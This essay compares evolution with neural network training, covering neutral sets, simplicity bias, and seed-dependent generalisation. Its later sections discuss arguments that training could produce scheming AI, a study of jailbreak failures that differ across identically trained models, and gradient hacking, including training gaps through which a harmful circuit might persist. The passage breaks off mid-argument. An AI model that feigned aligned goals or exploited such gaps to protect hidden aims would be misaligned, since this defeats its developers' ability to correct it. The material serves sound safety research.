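Some training methods use something like mutation, and their mathematics links evolution to gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a rule that adds a small random number to every weight. The rule keeps the change if the loss falls, and keeps it with probability e^(−βΔL) if the loss rises by ΔL. When the random numbers are small, with variance s², the weights behave as they would under gradient descent with learning rate βs²/2, plus random noise of equal strength in every direction.

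Kimura's formula for the chance of fixation implies that, in a population of N individuals with two copies of each gene, a mutation with advantage s is e^((4N−2)s) times as likely to become fixed as the reverse mutation. Similarly, under the rule that Whitelam and colleagues analysed, a step that lowers the loss by ΔL is e^(βΔL) times as likely to be kept as the reverse step. For a population that holds one genotype at a time, 4N − 2 therefore corresponds to β, and a small population corresponds to a noisy search.

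Noise of this kind does act along exact symmetries. In the two-weight network, it would move the weights back and forth along the curve ab = 1 indefinitely, and in the long run a would be as likely to lie between 1,000 and 2,000 as between 1 and 2. Stochastic gradient descent with errors in the training answers instead settles at (1, 1). A single genotype drifting through a neutral set is therefore a better model of random search than of ordinary training.

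Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, studied a simpler algorithm that tries N random changes at each step and keeps the best. They proved that its steps approach those of stochastic gradient descent as N grows and the steps shrink. With a finite N, the best change found differs from the gradient step, and they treat the difference as noise. Because N is the number of changes tried, it corresponds more closely to a population's supply of new mutations than to the number of individuals whose reproduction causes drift.

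A random direction in a space of more than about 100 dimensions is almost never within 30 degrees of the gradient. Random search can still work because gradient steps vary widely in direction. For a network with about 10,000 weights, Kucharavy and colleagues found that steps computed from different batches of four images were typically about 80 degrees apart. With 20 random changes per step, their algorithm reached over 60 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits in 800 steps, which is far below what gradient descent reaches on the same task.

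### How far does the likeness between flat minima and robust genotypes go?

Constant disturbance explains why training tends toward flat minima and evolution toward robust genotypes. If random changes with variance v hit every weight at a minimum, the loss rises by about ½v times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which is smaller in a flat region. In a large population, mutation lowers average fitness by the mutation rate times the share of mutations that are lethal, so robust genotypes lose less fitness. This similarity helps explain why stronger disturbance often leads to more tolerant solutions, both in digital organisms at high mutation rates and in networks trained with small batches.

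Altenberg's theorem requires mutation to be equally likely in both directions. If mutation is biased, a population can settle on fragile genotypes. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that training selects the flattest minimum only when the errors are equal across outputs. If they are unequal, a network can settle on sharp minima.

The mechanisms differ, however. A single lineage drifting through a neutral set gains no robustness, because the advantage appears only when many genotypes compete at once, whereas a single training run can move to a flatter minimum because each finite step leaves the weights slightly more balanced. Robustness is also measured by counting neighbours, which the chemistry of DNA fixes in advance, but rescaling the weights of a ReLU network changes its flatness without changing its function.

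Kucharavy and colleagues used the analogy with evolution to question whether flatness helps a network generalise. In evolution, flat fitness peaks are associated with tolerance of errors, so they expected networks at flat minima to detect each pattern in several redundant ways. They trained three networks on eight of the ten digits and tested them on all ten. The network with the flattest minimum coped best with corrupted images, but it was no better with the unfamiliar digits and did not learn them faster. They had trained that network with smaller batches than the others and with dropout, which switches off random units during training and encourages redundancy, so the experiment cannot show whether the flatness itself made the network more tolerant.

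## Which of the functions that fit the data does training tend to find?

Noise and step size move the weights among equally good solutions, but they may matter less than how much of weight space each solution occupies. These regions, called neutral sets, differ enormously in size, and a search that starts at random tends to find the large ones first. Biologists worked this out for RNA before anyone applied it to neural networks.

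### Common shapes arrive first

An RNA strand of L letters has 4^L possible sequences, but the number of structures it can fold into grows only as about 1.8^L (Mohanty, Greenbury and colleagues, 2023, *Maximum mutational robustness in genotype–phenotype maps follows a self-similar blancmange-like curve*). The average number of sequences per structure therefore more than doubles with each added letter, though few structures are close to that average. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues, 2019) reports a complete count for strands of 30 letters made only of G and C. Just 10.4 per cent of the structures had more sequences than average, but over 93 per cent of all sequences folded into them. These structures therefore had, on average, more than 100 times as many sequences each as the rest.

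Common structures also tolerate more mutations. In RNA, robustness is roughly

ρ ≈ 1 + log₄(f) / L

where f is the structure's share of all sequences. A 20-letter structure with a thousandth of the sequences would keep its shape after about 75 per cent of single mutations. Mohanty and colleagues proved that no neutral set can exceed the value this formula gives.

The size of a neutral set affects how soon evolution comes across it. Suppose a large, varied population has settled on one structure. With N individuals, L letters each and a mutation rate of μ per letter, about NLμ mutations arise in each generation. If a share φ of them produces a particular new structure, the median wait for its first appearance is

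T = ln 2 / (NLμφ)

With 200 mutations per generation, a structure produced by one mutation in a thousand appears within about four generations, while one produced by one mutation in a hundred million takes about 350,000 generations. The share of mutations that produce a given structure, φ, is roughly proportional to that structure's share of all sequences, although some common structures can't be reached at all from a given starting structure.

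Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, tested this by simulating populations of 20-letter RNAs, which can fold into 11,219 structures. The most common alternatives appeared after about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, more than 42 per cent of the reachable structures had still not appeared, and Schaper and Louis estimated that finding them all would take over 10 trillion generations.

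A rare structure can therefore lose to a common one that is less fit. In another simulation, 6.7 per cent of mutations led to one improved structure and 0.15 per cent led to a second, fitter one, and no single mutation could turn one into the other. The common structure was much more likely to take over the population, even when the rare one was much fitter. Schaper and Louis call this the "arrival of the frequent". It differs from the survival of the flattest because the fitter type often arrives too late to compete or never arrives.

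Natural RNAs also tend to have the shapes that random sequences most often produce. In *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021) used software to fold random sequences and natural RNAs that do not encode proteins, and sorted both into broad shapes. About a trillion such shapes are possible for strands of 126 letters, but the database of natural RNAs contained only 68, all among the most common in the random sample. Across six lengths, the frequency of a shape among random sequences predicted its frequency in the database, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.95. Transfer RNA was an exception, probably because biologists have studied it so heavily that it is overrepresented in the database. Selection must still have favoured RNAs that work, but it seems to have acted mostly on shapes that were easy to find.

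### Why random weights tend to compute simple functions

Ard Louis, who co-wrote the RNA work, later applied the same idea to neural networks. The parameter-function map, which links weights to functions, replaces the rule that folds a sequence. A function's volume is the probability that random weights will compute it.

The smallest example is a network with one input x, which is 0 or 1, that outputs 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise. It can compute four functions: always 0, always 1, copy the input and reverse the input. If w and b are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the two constant functions each have a volume of 3/8 and the other two each have 1/8. Random weights therefore produce a constant function three times out of four, although only half of the possible functions are constant.

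Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, gave a general reason to expect this, based on a result about any simple rule that turns inputs into outputs. Feed the rule random inputs, and let P(x) be the probability of output x. Someone who knows the rule can work out all the probabilities and give each output a code name, with shorter names for likelier outputs, much as Morse code has short signals for common letters. An output with a probability of 1/8 needs about 3 bits, and in general x needs about log₂(1/P(x)). The rule and the code name together are a complete description of x. If the rule itself is short, every likely output must therefore have a short description. The result is a bound:

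P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) + b)

Here K(x) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of x, which is the length of its shortest description, and a and b depend on the rule but not on x. For a network, the rule takes the weights as input and gives the function as output. The rule is short because a few lines of code can describe an architecture with millions of weights.

Under the bound, complex functions cannot have large volumes, but simple functions can have small ones. The bound does not prove that volumes differ at all, so any differences have to be measured. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* cites evidence of the same pattern in biology, where large neutral sets go with simple phenotypes in RNA folding, protein assembly and a model of the genes that control cell division in yeast.

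Valle Pérez and colleagues measured each function's volume, the share of weight settings that produce it, by drawing up to 10 billion random weight settings for the network with seven binary inputs that Zhang and colleagues also used. Some functions came up repeatedly, though almost certainly none would have if all 3.4 × 10^38 had been equally likely. The probability of the function ranked r was close to 1/(88.7r), which gives the most common one about 1 per cent of the total. If that formula holds for every function, volumes span about 39 orders of magnitude. All the common functions were simple, as measured by how well a compression method shortens the list of a function's 128 outputs.

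Zhang and colleagues also found that, among the 1,000 functions that training most often reached in this network, those with larger volumes tended to have flatter minima. The functions that always answer 0 or always answer 1 had the largest volumes and the flattest minima. This resembles the link between how common an RNA structure is and how robust it is.

### Do trained networks find functions in proportion to their volume?

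Training does not draw weights at random, so a function that occupies a large volume of weight space is not necessarily a likely result. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether it is in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units a million times to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Each run used the same 10,000 images, started from new random weights, and stopped when the network classified every training image correctly. They then recorded each trained network's answers on 100 other images and treated each distinct pattern of answers as a separate function.

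Volumes were estimated with a Gaussian process, a mathematical model of what an extremely wide network with random weights computes. This was used to calculate how often random weights that fit the training data would give each pattern. Of the 2^100 (about 10^30) possible patterns, a few tens made up 90 per cent of the probability, both for trained networks and for random ones that fit the data. For these common patterns, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Patterns found by both methods accounted for 97.7 per cent of the training runs. The trained networks got 1.88 per cent of the test images wrong on average, compared with 1.61 per cent for the random ones.

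The result held, with varying precision, for pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data, and for several optimisers. Adding max-pooling, a step that keeps only the strongest signal in each small patch of an image, improved accuracy on the clothing pictures and raised the probability of the best pattern, both in training and among random weights.

The agreement is impressive but less detailed than the number of patterns suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so about 100 error rates, one per image, predict the probability of each pattern fairly well. Much of the agreement may therefore come from both methods tending to misclassify the same images. The experiments also covered only two-way classification with 50 to 100 test examples, and nobody can check the agreement on rare patterns, because training almost never produces them.

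The study also could not show that simplicity was the cause, because the bias towards simple functions was always there. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, weakened this bias in networks whose units use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, by drawing their random weights from a wider bell curve. They trained tanh networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs of the seven-input problem and tested them on the other 64. Networks with the weaker bias did much worse than those with the stronger bias when the correct function was simple, and both did badly when it was very complex.

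Even under the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. The weaker bias failed because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so if each one's volume shrinks as 2^(−K), every level of complexity has about the same total volume. If each one's volume shrinks only as 2^(−0.9K), the total grows with complexity, and functions of complexity 100 together take up 256 times as much volume as those of complexity 20.

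The data then narrow the choice, since a function that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs fits 64 random examples only about once in 850 tries. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the total volume at each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the training data. The product predicted the main trends in which functions the trained networks found, for both strengths of bias and several sizes of training set.

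Widening the bell curve also changes where training starts, so the experiment does not fully separate a function's volume from the path that gradient descent takes to it. Networks trained on photographs and handwritten digits again did worse on new images when their starting weights came from a wider curve, but they were too large for the team to repeat the full calculation. Mingard and colleagues address why large networks generalise at all, not why some generalise better than others. They expect gradient descent to add useful biases of its own, and suggest that such biases account for much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4. The evidence that volume determines which function training finds is good for small classifiers but indirect for large language models.

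### Counting arguments about AI goals

The same issue underlies a dispute about whether advanced AI systems will have the goals their developers intend. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* describes a counting argument as one that starts from the premise that there are many more Xs than Ys and concludes that we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. For AI, the Xs are unintended goals that are compatible with good performance in training.

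The researcher Joe Carlsmith discussed a version of this question in a report on scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals while planning to gain power for other ends. Almost any ulterior goal could give an AI a reason to behave well in training, but an AI that isn't scheming needs goals that are acceptable in themselves. Possible schemers seem to far outnumber possible non-schemers, so training might be more likely to produce a schemer.

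Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would predict that networks fail on new data. In the odd-and-even experiment, all 2^100 ways to label the test images are compatible with a perfect training score, and more than half of them get between 47 and 53 images wrong. But trained networks got about two wrong. It is therefore wrong to give every function equal weight when predicting what a network will learn, and Belrose and Pope saw no better reason to give every goal equal weight.

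Some defenders answered that they had never meant to count functions. They think we should count settings of the weights, since many settings compute the same function. This avoids the objection, but the conclusion no longer follows easily, because nobody knows how much of weight space belongs to networks with one goal or another. At least one defender conceded that we don't yet understand weight space well enough to do the count.

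Others gave each goal a weight according to the length of its shortest description, with each extra bit halving it. Many unintended goals could then still outweigh the intended one. Suppose n unintended goals fit the training data as well as the intended goal does, and each takes d more bits to describe. The odds of ending up with one of them are

n × 2^(−d) to 1

Suppose each extra bit of description halves a goal's probability, and each unintended goal takes 10 more bits to describe than the intended one. The odds of training finding an unintended goal rather than the intended one are then about 1 to 10 if there are a hundred unintended goals, and about 10 to 1 if there are ten thousand. If an unintended goal has a shorter description than the intended one, that goal alone is more likely to be found. The number of unintended goals therefore still matters under a bias towards simplicity,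 but it tells us little without their description lengths. Nobody has measured the number or the description lengths for the goals of an AI system.

It is also uncertain whether description length is the right measure of simplicity. Belrose accepts that networks favour functions that are simple in some sense, but would be "shocked" if that sense had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. Results from Louis and his colleagues suggest otherwise for small networks. But their measures apply to lists of output labels, so it is hard to draw conclusions from them about the complexity of a goal.

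A further reply was that networks generalise today because researchers spent years developing methods to prevent overfitting, and nobody has yet done the same for scheming. This only partly explains why networks generalise. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite experiments in which networks generalised without the usual methods, such as weight decay, and the bias they measured exists before training begins. But a favourable bias is not guaranteed, because it depends on the network's design. The tanh networks with widely spread weights could fit their training data but generalised poorly.

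### A simple function may not be the intended one

Simplicity depends partly on the architecture. With a second input, the one-input network above would output 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive. No setting of its weights can compute "exactly one input is 1". To do so, w₁ + b and w₂ + b would both have to be positive while b was not, but then w₁ + w₂ + b would also be positive, and the network would wrongly output 1 when both inputs are 1. This function therefore has zero volume in the network, although it takes only five words to describe and a network with a hidden layer can compute it easily. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that several measures of complexity tracked volume in their small network but did not fully agree with one another, and they left open which best captures the regularities of real data.

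A function that fits the data may be simple because it relies on a shortcut. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that when engineers have failed for decades to solve a problem, a trivial solution that seems to work probably depends on a superficial feature of the training examples. A bias towards simplicity could therefore favour the wrong solution, but only if the training examples don't rule out the shortcut. One of the paper's remedies uses a small network to detect such shortcuts.

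A function can also fit the data without representing the objective. A network that classifies digits perfectly doesn't need to calculate its own error or represent the goal of making few mistakes. The volume argument is about which outputs a network gives, not how it computes them.

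## Do networks with equal training loss behave alike on new inputs?

Two networks can fit the same training data equally well and still give different answers on inputs outside that data. The biological counterpart is cryptic genetic variation, meaning conditionally neutral variants whose effects stay hidden until the environment or other genes change.

### Hidden variation in fruit flies

The best-known experiments concern Hsp90, a protein that helps many other proteins keep their working shape. In *Hsp90 as a capacitor for morphological evolution* (1998), Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist studied fruit flies that had one defective copy of the Hsp90 gene or were raised on food containing a drug that blocks the protein. A small minority grew deformed eyes, wings, legs or bristles. The kind of deformity depended on the strain, which suggested that each strain already carried its own variants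 and that Hsp90 had been masking their effects.

Rutherford and Lindquist then bred the affected flies with one another. Within several generations the deformities became common and began to appear even in flies with normal Hsp90. This could happen if, for example, a fly becomes deformed when it carries more than six variants of a certain kind, and a shortage of Hsp90 lowers the limit to three. A fly with four variants would then look normal until its Hsp90 ran short. Crossing affected flies combines their variants, and offspring with seven or more would be deformed whatever their Hsp90 level.

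In 2010 Valeria Specchia and colleagues reported that a shortage of Hsp90 in flies also activates transposons, stretches of DNA that can move around the genome, so some of the deformities may come from new mutations. Kerry Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues measured the shapes of yeast cells and found that Hsp90 tended to dampen the effects of variants from natural populations but amplify the effects of new mutations (*Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90*, 2016). They attribute this to natural selection, which keeps the variants whose effects Hsp90 happens to hide and removes many of the others.

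On that account, hidden variation needs no special protection, because it is what remains after selection removes variants with visible effects. Yeast gene deletions that looked harmless in one growth medium but harmful in another show that conditional effects are common enough to supply it. Training likewise puts no direct pressure on behaviour that the training examples don't test.

Training a network once produces only one of the possible outcomes, so researchers train the same network repeatedly with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its starting weights and the order of its training examples.

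### One score, many behaviours

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), R. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

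In the same year, Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues gave the problem its usual name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently in use. They found examples in medical imaging, language processing and health risk prediction. The usual test on held-out data cannot reveal the problem, because those data come from the same source as the training data and leave out the same inputs.

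The bracket-checking Transformers that Li and colleagues trained varied widely in how they handled 1,000 badly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network that counts brackets accepts all of these strings, and one that checks nesting rejects them all. Of the 270 networks, 66 accepted every string, 28 rejected at least 90 per cent (three of these rejected every string), and the other 176 fell in between.

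Some of this spread comes from differences in the networks' design. Of the 66 perfect counters, 61 had a single layer, and no single-layer network learned to check nesting. But among networks with the same design, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the training examples could shift the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points in the most extreme cases. The two sources of randomness mattered about equally.

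Eighteen single-layer networks judged the unusual strings by their first symbol. They must have used another rule on ordinary strings, because the first-symbol rule accepts half of the incorrect ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training and that later circuitry overrides it only on familiar strings. Weight decay seems to remove the rule, since all 18 networks were among the 30 single-layer networks trained without weight decay, and the 60 trained with it all counted brackets.

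### Ten networks that draw arrows

Image generators allow failure to be measured on a smoother scale. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained ten diffusion models to draw an arrow at a requested angle. These networks start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. All ten were trained on the same 10,000 pictures, which covered every whole degree from 45 to 315, and differed only in the seed. The researchers then requested the 89 whole-degree angles missing from the training pictures.

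| Networks | Average error on trained angles | Average error on new angles | New arrows within 5 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2° to 0.3° | 0.5° to 1.9° | 99.9% to 100% |
| 3 | 0.3° to 0.4° | 8° to 15° | 32% to 63% |
| 3 | about 0.3° | 43° to 59° | 37% to 53% |

A user could not tell from the first column of errors which kind of network they had. The networks disagreed more at angles further from the training range. Within 10 degrees of that range, the ten networks drew 99.2 per cent of arrows correctly on average. The worst failures came near 0 degrees, the angle furthest from any training picture, where one of the three weakest networks drew X-shaped blobs. With only ten runs, the true rate of failures like those of the three weakest networks could be from about 11 to 60 per cent.

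Separate runs sometimes agree outside the training range. Sethi and colleagues also trained three networks to draw circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels. All three drew at least half of the circles correctly at every larger radius up to 24 pixels, and all three failed from 27 upwards, so their design or their data probably set the limit. Results for the arrows varied much more between runs, possibly because of how the angles were presented. Sethi and colleagues gave the network each angle as a sine and a cosine, so 359 degrees and 1 degree are close together in the input, and every missing angle lies within 45 degrees of a trained one. This may allow the network to learn a good solution without making training certain to find it, but they did not test this explanation.

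### Identically trained language models

People who test the safety of language models usually examine one trained model and attribute its weaknesses to its data and safety training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it has learned to refuse.

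The researchers started from 25 data recipes, which are ways of selecting and filtering text. For each recipe, they took three models of a billion weights from separate runs of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They then put each model through the same post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, twice with the examples in a different order, producing 150 models. Each model gave 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and the researchers recorded how often it failed to refuse. The table gives the average correlation between two models' failure rates on each prompt, corrected for sampling noise.

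| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Two models from separate runs on the same data were therefore almost as different as two models trained on different data. A correlation of 0.779 is still high, but some of that agreement exists because every model refuses the most obvious requests and is vulnerable to the strongest jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues could estimate these shared effects on 1,212 prompts and subtract them. The gap in correlation between pairs with a common pretraining run and pairs with only a common recipe then widened from 0.210 to 0.525.

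Each pretraining run produced a distinctive pattern of failures. Given one model's failure rates, the researchers could always pick out the other model from the same run among all 75 runs. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, they succeeded 98 per cent of the time.

Models pretrained with the same random seed were only slightly more alike than models pretrained with different seeds. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, so all three runs had the same starting weights and order of text. Even then, graphics processors do not carry out every calculation in exactly the same way each time, and small differences can grow over a long run. The three models had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models trained on the same data with different seeds. Sharing only the starting weights, or only the order of the text, had no detectable effect.

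The data mattered more for how often a model failed than for which prompts it failed on. The recipe accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in the average failure rate, the pretraining run for 32 per cent and the post-training order for 19 per cent. But comparing two recipes using one model from each ranked them in the opposite order from using all six models from each in 23.4 per cent of cases.

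One reason for caution is that the runs shared a training procedure, which does not guarantee exactly the same loss. The automatic judge also missed many refusals, and an audit lowered its estimate of the average failure rate from 53 to 28 per cent. Human labels on 1,200 responses confirmed that models from the same run agree more than models from different runs, but the gap was 0.156, compared with 0.203 from the judge. Chang and colleagues tested models with up to a billion weights, far fewer than commercial models have. In that range the gap showed no sign of vanishing with size, at 0.204 for 150 million weights, 0.211 for 300 million and 0.171 for a billion. If it persists in much larger models, a safety test on one training run is a weaker guide to the next run on the same data than developers may suppose, and unwanted behaviour that shows only in some contexts would be especially easy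 to miss.

### Do networks that behave alike work alike inside?

Networks that behave alike can have different mechanisms, and networks with similar mechanisms can behave differently, so differences on new inputs do not by themselves show how much the internals differ. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) began with an extreme case, comparing a recurrent network of four noisy units, which feed back into one another, with a simple chain whose signals travel one way. Two steps after an input, both give the same output with the same probability. No number of tests of that kind can distinguish them, but recording a single internal unit does so with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

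He and colleagues then examined 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units. The networks had learned to read a string of zeros and ones and report after each digit whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 were fully accurate. To find which units store the running answer, the researchers let a network read two different strings, copied the values of some units from one reading into the other, and checked whether the later output followed the copied values. They tried every set of units in 512 situations and looked for the smallest set that worked more than 90 per cent of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

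To answer later, a network that reads one digit at a time must record in its units whether the count so far is odd or even, so the 30 networks could differ only in how widely they spread this record. The threshold also exaggerates some of the differences, since a set of units that works 89 per cent of the time fails the test and one that works 91 per cent of the time passes. In ten of the networks, the size of the smallest set that passes changed during training while accuracy stayed the same.

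The same method gave more mixed results for language models. He and colleagues compared the original GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differed from one another only in seed. All six models chose the right one of two names to complete a sentence at least 98.9 per cent of the time. The original needed three attention heads for this task, while the other five needed two each. With a stricter threshold of 95 per cent, some of the five needed two and others three.

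### When two circuits are one mechanism

A circuit is a small part of a network that can carry out a task with the rest switched off or replaced. Researchers often treat different circuits as evidence of different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows why that inference can fail. If two connections are redundant, a method that cuts connections one at a time removes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. Two searches that test them in opposite orders therefore each keep a different one, and return different circuits from the same network.

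Bayat Makou and colleagues found this in practice when they gave five language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, a copying task in which a sequence of words starts to repeat and the model has to supply the next word. They ran an automatic search for the circuit three times each on common words, rare words and groups in between, which gave 75 circuits across the five models. The circuits for rare words were larger and contained different connections, yet the connections specific to one group of words worked about as well on the others. In every model above 70 million weights, a core of connections common to most groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

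Repeated searches on words from the same group also gave different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small Transformers on two rules that used separate components. The same procedure found the differences in both structure and function. The researchers compare the variation among circuits to degeneracy in biology, where structurally different elements can perform the same function.

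Each set of circuits came from one model with different inputs, so this experiment cannot show that separately trained networks share a mechanism. It does undermine any claim that they have different mechanisms if the only evidence is that an automatic search returned different circuits. This objection does not apply to the count of hidden units by He and colleagues, because they tested every combination of units, so search order did not matter. Their count still does not show that the 30 networks use different algorithms.

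In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) found evidence of similarity on a larger scale. They trained a Transformer with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads from four seeds. They then made small random changes to the weights of one head at a time and recorded, for each of many words in context, whether the changes that made the model worse overall also made that word less likely. This gave 16 numbers per word, which they reduced to a two-dimensional map. In all four networks, the same kinds of text, such as the ends of words, numbers and repeated phrases, tended to fall in the same parts of the map, and the maps developed in similar ways during training.

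Wang and colleagues describe the four maps as remarkably similar with some differences, but this is more a visual judgement than a measurement. The mapping method also distorts large distances, although they checked the main features against the original numbers. Since all four networks learned from the same text, the shared layout may reflect the text as much as the networks. The networks could share this layout and still differ in detail on the scale that He and colleagues measured.

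Internal differences can also help to predict behaviour on new inputs. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that, on ordinary strings, separated the positions where a closing bracket had come too early from the rest. Among networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head rejected most of the badly nested strings. The absence of such a head was a weaker predictor, because a third of the networks that rejected most of those strings did not have one.

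Networks with these heads tended to follow the nesting rule, but often not because of the heads. When Li and colleagues replaced every head's attention with an even spread over the string, accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6 per cent on average, but behaviour on the badly nested strings changed substantially. Disabling one common type of head even made networks follow the nesting rule more often. As with lowering Hsp90, the change looked almost harmless until the inputs were unusual.

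Whether this variation matters depends on the question. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that researchers who average over seeds have already decided to treat differences between runs as noise. That is reasonable for a claim about what a kind of network tends to learn, but someone who relies on one particular network needs to know which of the possible behaviours it has.

### What makes separate runs agree?

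A network's design can narrow the range of behaviour. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time, on the same bracket strings. Every LSTM that learned the task rejected more than 60 per cent of the badly nested strings, and none became a pure counter, whereas the Transformers covered the whole range. The training data can also narrow the range, but more data of the same kind may not help. When Sethi and colleagues increased the number of training pictures from 10,000 to 80,000 without widening the ranges of sizes, positions, angles or counts, performance outside those ranges changed no more than it varied between seeds.

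Including more combinations of shape and colour in the training pictures had a much larger effect. In another experiment, Sethi and colleagues trained networks to draw one of four shapes in one of eight colours, and tested them on combinations left out of training. Each network trained on about 15,000 pictures, which together included every shape and every colour.

| Combinations in training | Correct on unseen combinations | Standard deviation across three seeds |
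|---|---|---|
| 8 of 32 | 38% | 38 points |
| 16 of 32 | 90% | 18 points |
| 24 of 32 | 100% | 0 points |

The result depended heavily on the seed when training included few combinations, but all three networks were right every time when it included three quarters of them. Other pairs of skills mostly improved too as training covered more combinations, but shape and number did not. Even with three quarters of the combinations in training, networks drew the wrong shape in 90 per cent of cases, mostly because neighbouring objects merged.

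More variety does not bring steady improvement, as Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found in *Sometimes I am a Tree*. They trained small Transformers to turn statements into questions. To turn "The dog that can bark will run" into a question, English moves "will", the main clause's auxiliary verb. A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb and produces "Can the dog that bark will run?" Both rules gave the same answer on every training question. The networks also had to copy statements word for word, and Qin and colleagues varied the structures of those statements. They ran each version with 50 seeds, and every network formed ordinary questions perfectly.

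None of the 50 networks learned the English rule when the copied statements never had a clause between the subject and its verb, as "The dog that can bark will run" does. The runs gave the same result because nothing in the data indicated that rule. When all the copied statements did have such a clause, the outcome depended on how many different sentence structures they covered. With fewer than five, the networks memorised those structures and handled new ones badly. With 50 or more, they reliably learned the English rule. Between about five and twenty, different runs learned different rules, and a single run could switch back and forth between rules while its training loss and its accuracy on ordinary questions held steady, so when training stopped could matter as much as the seed.

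A moderate increase in variety can therefore widen the range of outcomes, and a larger one can then narrow it. Networks that agree may still not have learned the intended rule. In another version, 99 per cent of the copied statements had no clause between the subject and its verb. Once the remaining 1 per cent covered enough different structures, the networks again settled on one rule, but it was the simpler one, which produces the wrong question.

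## Does exact credit for every weight make a network's internals track its objective?

Separate training runs can learn different rules that fit the training examples equally well. But if Pope and Belrose are right that gradient descent would dismantle and reuse the circuitry behind a secret plan, trained networks should not differ in whether they have such a plan.

The argument is that training can adjust every part of the network because every weight gets exact credit. The number of weights is also limited, so any weights that serve a secret plan could be doing something useful instead. On this view, a secret plan always makes the network do somewhat worse on its objective than it could, and training keeps weakening the plan until it is gone.

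### Why harmful parts last longer in genomes

A genome can carry a harmful variant for a long time because selection acts on whole organisms. Suppose one variant raises fitness by 3 per cent and a harmful variant next to it on the DNA lowers fitness by 1 per cent. Carriers of both gain about 2 per cent, so the two spread together until recombination separates them. In a network, gradient descent would strengthen the helpful part and weaken the harmful one in the same step.

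The AI researcher Beren Millidge draws this contrast in Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023). Gradient hacking is a hypothetical strategy in which one part of a network steers the training updates to protect itself. Millidge thinks it is probably impossible under ideal gradient descent. If one part makes another give wrong answers, a single update weakens the first part, changes its inputs and outputs, and makes the rest of the network less sensitive to it.

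The update depends only on the slope of the loss at the current weights, so a part gets no protection from having lowered the loss in the past. A circuit would not be protected even if removing it would sharply raise the loss. The slope at the current weights does not reflect a sharp rise some distance away, so training would continue until the loss rose, then repair the damage in later steps.

Real training is less exact. Engineers cap very large gradients, which slows the removal of a part with very large weights. They average gradients over batches, so a part that hurts on one example and helps on another can receive almost no net update. Some architectures block gradients at certain points. A harmful part in a very flat region of the loss landscape could last a whole training run. Optimisers such as Adam also use running averages of past gradients. Millidge thinks engineers could find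 most of these gaps by inspection, though cancellation within batches would be hard to spot. He is confident partly because he tried and failed to build a gradient hacker by hand, but he says he may not have been inventive enough.

His account covers parts of a network that raise the training loss, but a plan that has never affected an output in training does not raise it.

### Objections to the argument

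One critic of Pope and Belrose's essay replied that if an agent behaves well in training only to further an ulterior goal, training will improve its planning and knowledge, because these raise its score, but will not correct the goal. If g stands for the agent's goal, and if every goal leads to the same outputs in training, then

∂L/∂g = 0

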